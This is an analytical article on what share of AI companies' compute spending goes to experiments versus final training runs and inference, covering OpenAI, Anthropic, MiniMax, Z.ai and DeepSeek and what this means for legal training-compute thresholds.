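Experiments make up most of OpenAI's total compute only if they cost more than final runs and inference combined. If final runs cost $480 million and all R&D compute cost $5 billion, this holds as long as inference cost less than about $4 billion. If R&D compute cost only $4 billion, the limit for inference drops to about $3 billion. The sums in the table are illustrative and all assume final runs cost $480 million.

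| Assumption for 2024 | R&D compute | Inference | Experiments as share of all compute | Share of R&D outside final runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI's figures | $5.00 billion | $1.80 billion | 66% | 90% |
| Inference equal to audited cost of revenue | $5.00 billion | $2.65 billion | 59% | 90% |
| Inference from the Azure documents | $5.00 billion | $3.77 billion | 52% | 90% |
| Azure inference, no doubling of research compute | $4.00 billion | $3.77 billion | 45% | 88% |
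| Azure inference, total held at $6.8 billion | $3.03 billion | $3.77 billion | 38% | 84% |

The 38% case would mean that compute made up only 39% of OpenAI's R&D expenses in 2024. That is low compared with 2025, when Microsoft's charges alone made up 55%, but it is close to the 42% implied by Epoch AI's estimate for that year, so it can't be ruled out. Even in this case, final training runs would have to cost $1.5 billion, three times the estimate, to account for half of R&D compute. The evidence best fits inference spending near $3 billion and R&D compute spending between $4 billion and $5 billion, which would put experiments at 50% to 57% of total compute spending.

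## What the estimate means for reading training-compute figures

Epoch AI's estimate covers only OpenAI in 2024. The group has since repeated the calculation for two much smaller Chinese companies, and the narrow claim holds for both, though less certainly for one.

### MiniMax and Z.ai

The language-model developers MiniMax and Z.ai listed their shares in Hong Kong in January 2026, and their filings disclosed their R&D compute spending. Estimates for these companies therefore avoid the weakest part of the OpenAI estimate, which required interpreting leaked projections and doubling an amortised charge. Denain and Wu used spending figures of $141 million for MiniMax (October 2024 to September 2025) and $216 million for Z.ai (July 2024 to June 2025). They estimated the cost of the final runs as Epoch AI had done for OpenAI, counting models released in a window one quarter later. Final runs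 made up 22.6% of R&D compute spending at MiniMax and 12.3% at Z.ai, compared with 9.6% at OpenAI.

That is only about $32 million for MiniMax and $27 million for Z.ai, so a single model can change the result a lot. At MiniMax that model is Hailuo 02, whose training compute can't be determined from what the company has published. Denain and Wu give a median cost of $18 million, with a 90% interval from $5 million to $51 million. They think the median is reasonable because Hailuo brought in about a third of MiniMax's revenue in 2025. Without the Hailuo models, MiniMax's share falls to 12.2%, with an interval from 6.4% to 23.5%. That understates the true share, because the R&D total still includes whatever MiniMax spent developing Hailuo.

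If Hailuo 02 cost $51 million, MiniMax's final runs would make up about 48% of its R&D compute. If the company's other models also cost as much as the top of their interval, the share would be about 60% and the narrow claim would be false. These two errors could easily occur together, because a high rental price or low utilisation raises the cost of every model. The claim is therefore likely to be true of MiniMax, but less certain than it is for OpenAI.

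In a separate breakdown of spending at three AI companies, Epoch AI puts MiniMax's R&D compute at $142 million for the first nine months of 2025. That is slightly more than Denain and Wu's figure for a full year that includes those nine months, so the two pieces must differ in their dates or in what they count. If the nine-month figure is right, a full year at the same rate would cost about $189 million, and final runs would be 17% of it. Z.ai's true share is probably below 12.3% too, because its disclosed figure covers only fees to outside compute providers, not the hardware it owns.

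All three results also depend on the same guess about timing. When spending grows quickly, comparing this year's R&D spending with models trained earlier understates the share that went to final runs. OpenAI's compute spending has roughly tripled each year. If its models finished training three months earlier, on average, than Epoch AI's window assumes, the matching R&D spending would be about $3.8 billion and the share about 13%. The correction is modest, but it would shift the shares for all three companies in the same direction, so their agreement is weaker confirmation than three independent tests would be.

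### What Anthropic has disclosed

Anthropic is much closer to OpenAI in size. Press reports in December 2025 put its training costs for the year at $4.1 billion and its gross margin at 40% of $4.5 billion in revenue. Epoch AI counts the training costs as R&D compute and the remaining 60% of revenue, $2.7 billion, as inference. R&D would then be about 60% of the two combined, a smaller share than OpenAI's in 2024. Epoch AI calls its Anthropic figures "somewhat speculative" because second-hand reports leave the accounting definitions unclear.

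Anthropic's own accounts support the total. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on October 26 for a planned public share sale, made its finances available for the first time. Sacra's *Anthropic*, a profile by an investment research firm, puts the company's compute and infrastructure costs at $4.381 billion for the first nine months of 2025. Third-quarter costs were about $2.0 billion. Costs for the first quarter of 2026 were about $3.4 billion, based on subtracting the second-quarter figure that Forlini (2026) reports in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* from the half-year total in EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026). If costs for the fourth quarter of 2025 fell between those two quarterly figures, compute for 2025 cost $6.4 billion to $7.8 billion, a range that includes the $6.8 billion sum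 of Epoch AI's two parts.

Compute and infrastructure appear as one expense, which Sacra notes includes more than the cost of serving customers, and none of these accounts of Anthropic's filing gives a figure for final training runs. The filing also lacks the numbers outsiders would need to estimate inference spending and subtract it. Strauss and O'Reilly (2026), in *Anthropic Needs to Disclose Its Tokenomics Before Its IPO*, list among the omissions the volume of text and other data that Anthropic's models process for customers, the cost per unit, and how much of the company's contracted capacity is in use. They add that Anthropic increasingly leases equipment instead of buying cloud services, and accounts for the leases more like investments. Future expense figures will therefore need the same kind of adjustment as OpenAI's amortised research compute. The amounts are now far larger, with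 Anthropic's compute and infrastructure spending at nearly $10 billion for the third quarter of 2026 alone, according to You.

The table applies the available final-run shares to each company's R&D compute. The last column is illustrative, and for MiniMax and Z.ai it combines figures from slightly different periods.

| Company and period | R&D compute | Inference | Final runs as share of R&D compute | Experiments as share of all compute |
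|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | $5.0 billion | $1.8 billion | 9.6% | 66% |
| Anthropic, 2025 | $4.1 billion | $2.7 billion | unknown | 47% to 55%, if the share is between MiniMax's and OpenAI's |
| MiniMax, first nine months of 2025 | $142 million | $38 million | 22.6% | 61% |
| Z.ai, first half of 2025 | $183 million | $9 million | 12.3% | 84% |

The headline claim holds easily for Z.ai, mainly because the company had so little usage to pay for. It may or may not hold for Anthropic.

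### A share of dollars is not a share of FLOP

These shares all measure spending, while published training-compute figures are usually in FLOP. Because experiments tend to use chips less efficiently, final runs account for a larger share of FLOP than of spending.

Nobody has published the size of this gap at OpenAI, but its effect is easy to calculate. If final runs take a share *s* of the money, and experiments achieve a fraction *r* of the utilisation of final runs, then:

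final runs' share of FLOP = s / (s + (1 − s) × r)

| Company | Share of dollars | Share of FLOP if experiments are half as efficient | If a third as efficient | Value of *r* at which final runs reach half |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 9.6% | 18% | 24% | 0.11 |
| Z.ai | 12.3% | 22% | 30% | 0.14 |
| MiniMax | 22.6% | 37% | 47% | 0.29 |

For OpenAI, final runs would account for half of the FLOP only if experiments were about nine times less efficient than final runs. That gap seems too large, so the narrow claim probably still holds when compute is measured in FLOP. For MiniMax, experiments would need to be only three and a half times less efficient.

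The efficiency gap between final runs and experiments may also be shrinking, because reinforcement learning makes up a growing part of final runs and uses chips poorly. Denain and Wu assume 5% to 20% utilisation for it in their main text but 1% to 10% in the appendix, an inconsistency that shows how little outsiders know about this. A final run that is largely reinforcement learning might be no more efficient than the experiments before it.

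### What a published training cost leaves out

The best-known published cost is that of DeepSeek-V3, a language model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. In its December 2024 technical report, DeepSeek put the cost at $5.576 million, based on 2.788 million hours on H800 chips at an assumed rental price of $2 an hour. It added that this covers only the official training run and excludes earlier research and trials of architectures, algorithms and data. People have often quoted the number without that qualification, as if it were the cost of developing the model from scratch.

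Dividing the figure by the shares above does not give a sound estimate of what DeepSeek-V3 cost to develop. The result would be $25 million using 22.6% and $58 million using 9.6%, but the shares describe a whole company's research. Much of that research serves several models at once, so there is no correct way to assign it to one of them.

The company-wide ratio also depends on release dates. If OpenAI had released GPT-4.5 a few weeks later, outside Epoch AI's window, R&D compute would have cost about sixty times as much as final runs instead of ten times, without any change in what a single model cost to develop. For one typical model, the older estimate of 1.2 to 4 times the final run may be more accurate, although the evidence for it is thin. A model may need few trials of its own if it is a small update to an existing one, or a great many if it is a first attempt at a new method. DeepSeek's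 $5.6 million is therefore a minimum for the cost of developing V3, and OpenAI's accounts can't show how much more DeepSeek spent.

### When final runs shrink and research grows

Published training-compute figures can also mislead people about whether a company's spending is rising or falling. OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, about five months after GPT-4.5, and Epoch AI argued the following month that GPT-5 had probably used less training compute than GPT-4.5. Each earlier whole-number generation of GPT had used about 100 times more than the one before it.

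According to Epoch AI, reasoning techniques that researchers developed around September 2024 made extra post-training so productive that a model could reach the same performance with roughly a tenth of the pre-training. In Epoch AI's example, the pre-training cost of a model like GPT-4.5 falls from $200 million to $20 million, with no increase in the cost of post-training. The tenfold saving is a rough figure based on limited data, and it varies with the test.

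OpenAI could have applied the same post-training techniques to a model as large as GPT-4.5. According to Epoch AI, that would have taken more experiments, more specialised data and more time than the company had while Anthropic's models were outperforming its own at programming. So it pushed post-training as far as it could on a smaller model. OpenAI's R&D compute spending was rising over the same period, from about $5 billion in 2024 to a projected $9 billion in 2025, so the smaller size of its newest flagship did not reflect a decline in effort.

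Epoch AI also says that GPT-5 probably took more compute to develop than GPT-4.5 once experiments are included. This is less certain, because the $9 billion covers the whole company, including video models and research on later systems. OpenAI has not published the training compute of either model. The rise in R&D compute is well supported, since Microsoft alone charged OpenAI more than $10 billion for R&D in 2025, even if some of that was really for serving free users. Epoch AI expected the fall in training compute to be temporary and predicted that GPT-6 would probably use more than GPT-4.5.

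### Can followers skip the experiments?

If 90% of the money goes to finding out what works, a competitor who already knows what works could in theory save most of it. Denain and Wu describe several ways this knowledge can spread. Competitors can pick up ideas from papers and rumours, train on a leading model's outputs (distillation), or study the model's behaviour to work out how its developer built it. Even knowing that something is possible helps, because researchers then have a better idea of where to look.

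On this theory, companies behind the frontier should need fewer experiments, so final runs should take a larger share of their R&D compute. MiniMax's share, 22.6%, fits this prediction. Anthropic has also accused MiniMax of a distillation campaign that extracted over 13 million exchanges from Claude. Z.ai's share, 12.3%, is close to OpenAI's. The testing firm Andon Labs found that Z.ai's GLM-5 model often identifies itself as Claude, which hints at distillation, but a model can also pick up that habit from AI-written text on the web. Denain and Wu regard the evidence as inconclusive.

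The evidence for the theory is even weaker without Hailuo, a video model, because MiniMax then has about the same share as Z.ai. The only case that supports the theory may therefore depend on a guess about that model.

The ratio is also a poor test of the theory. Borrowed knowledge can make the final run cheaper as well as the experiments, as reasoning techniques did for pre-training. A follower that saves the same proportion on both will have the same ratio as the leader while spending far less. MiniMax and Z.ai spent about 35 and 23 times less on R&D compute than OpenAI did in 2024. That difference matters more for judging whether imitation is cheap than whether final runs took 12% or 23% of the total. But small budgets show that imitation is cheap only if the resulting models match the leader's. A follower also still has to test borrowed ideas on its own chips and data.

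### Legal thresholds

Some laws use training compute to decide which models need extra oversight. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its cumulative training compute exceeds 10²⁵ FLOP. California's SB 53, enacted in 2025, sets its threshold at 10²⁶ operations. At 30% utilisation, the central estimate for GPT-4.5 is about 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP, which exceeds both thresholds. The central estimate for GPT-4o, 2.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, exceeds only the European one.

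The two laws count slightly more than most published figures do. The preamble to the AI Act includes compute used for activities intended to improve the model before deployment, such as pre-training, synthetic data generation and fine-tuning. The European Commission's July 2025 guidelines also count the compute a developer uses to generate training data for the model. SB 53 counts the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification. The European wording, read broadly, might cover some derisking runs, but its examples all feed directly into the finished model.

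Most R&D compute therefore never counts towards either threshold. At $2.12 per H100-hour and 10% to 30% utilisation, OpenAI's $4.5 billion of experiments would use roughly 8 to 23 times the compute threshold in California's SB 53. A company could spend all of that on thousands of small trials without any of them triggering the law. But SB 53 applies to developers that have trained a large enough model, whether or not they release it, so a failed full-size run could count even though Epoch AI would class it as an experiment.

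There are good reasons to tie the threshold to one model. People can misuse, steal or lose control of a particular model, whereas a thousand small experiments may produce nothing dangerous. A developer can also predict the FLOP of a planned run, and an inspector can check the total afterwards against the size of the model and its training data. A threshold for R&D compute would instead depend on company accounts, and OpenAI's leaked and audited figures differ by billions of dollars in what they count as research. It would also apply to a company that spent heavily on many harmless models.

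The main weakness of the single-model threshold is that experiments change what a given amount of training compute can achieve. A tenfold saving of the kind Epoch AI describes would cut a model's training compute from 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP to 2 × 10²⁵, well below California's threshold, with no loss of ability. Companies that later learn the same methods could stay below it too. Lawmakers can lower the threshold as methods improve, but they would need to know how quickly methods are improving, which they can't learn from published training compute alone.

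R&D compute is a better measure of how much research a developer is doing, and perhaps of how soon stronger models will follow, while the compute of the final run is still the better guide to one model's scale. SB 53 already combines a test for the model with one for the company, since its stricter duties apply only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. Revenue is easy to check but is a poor measure of research. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes compute allocation as one of three measures for the public to follow, and the company plans to let outside evaluators monitor it.
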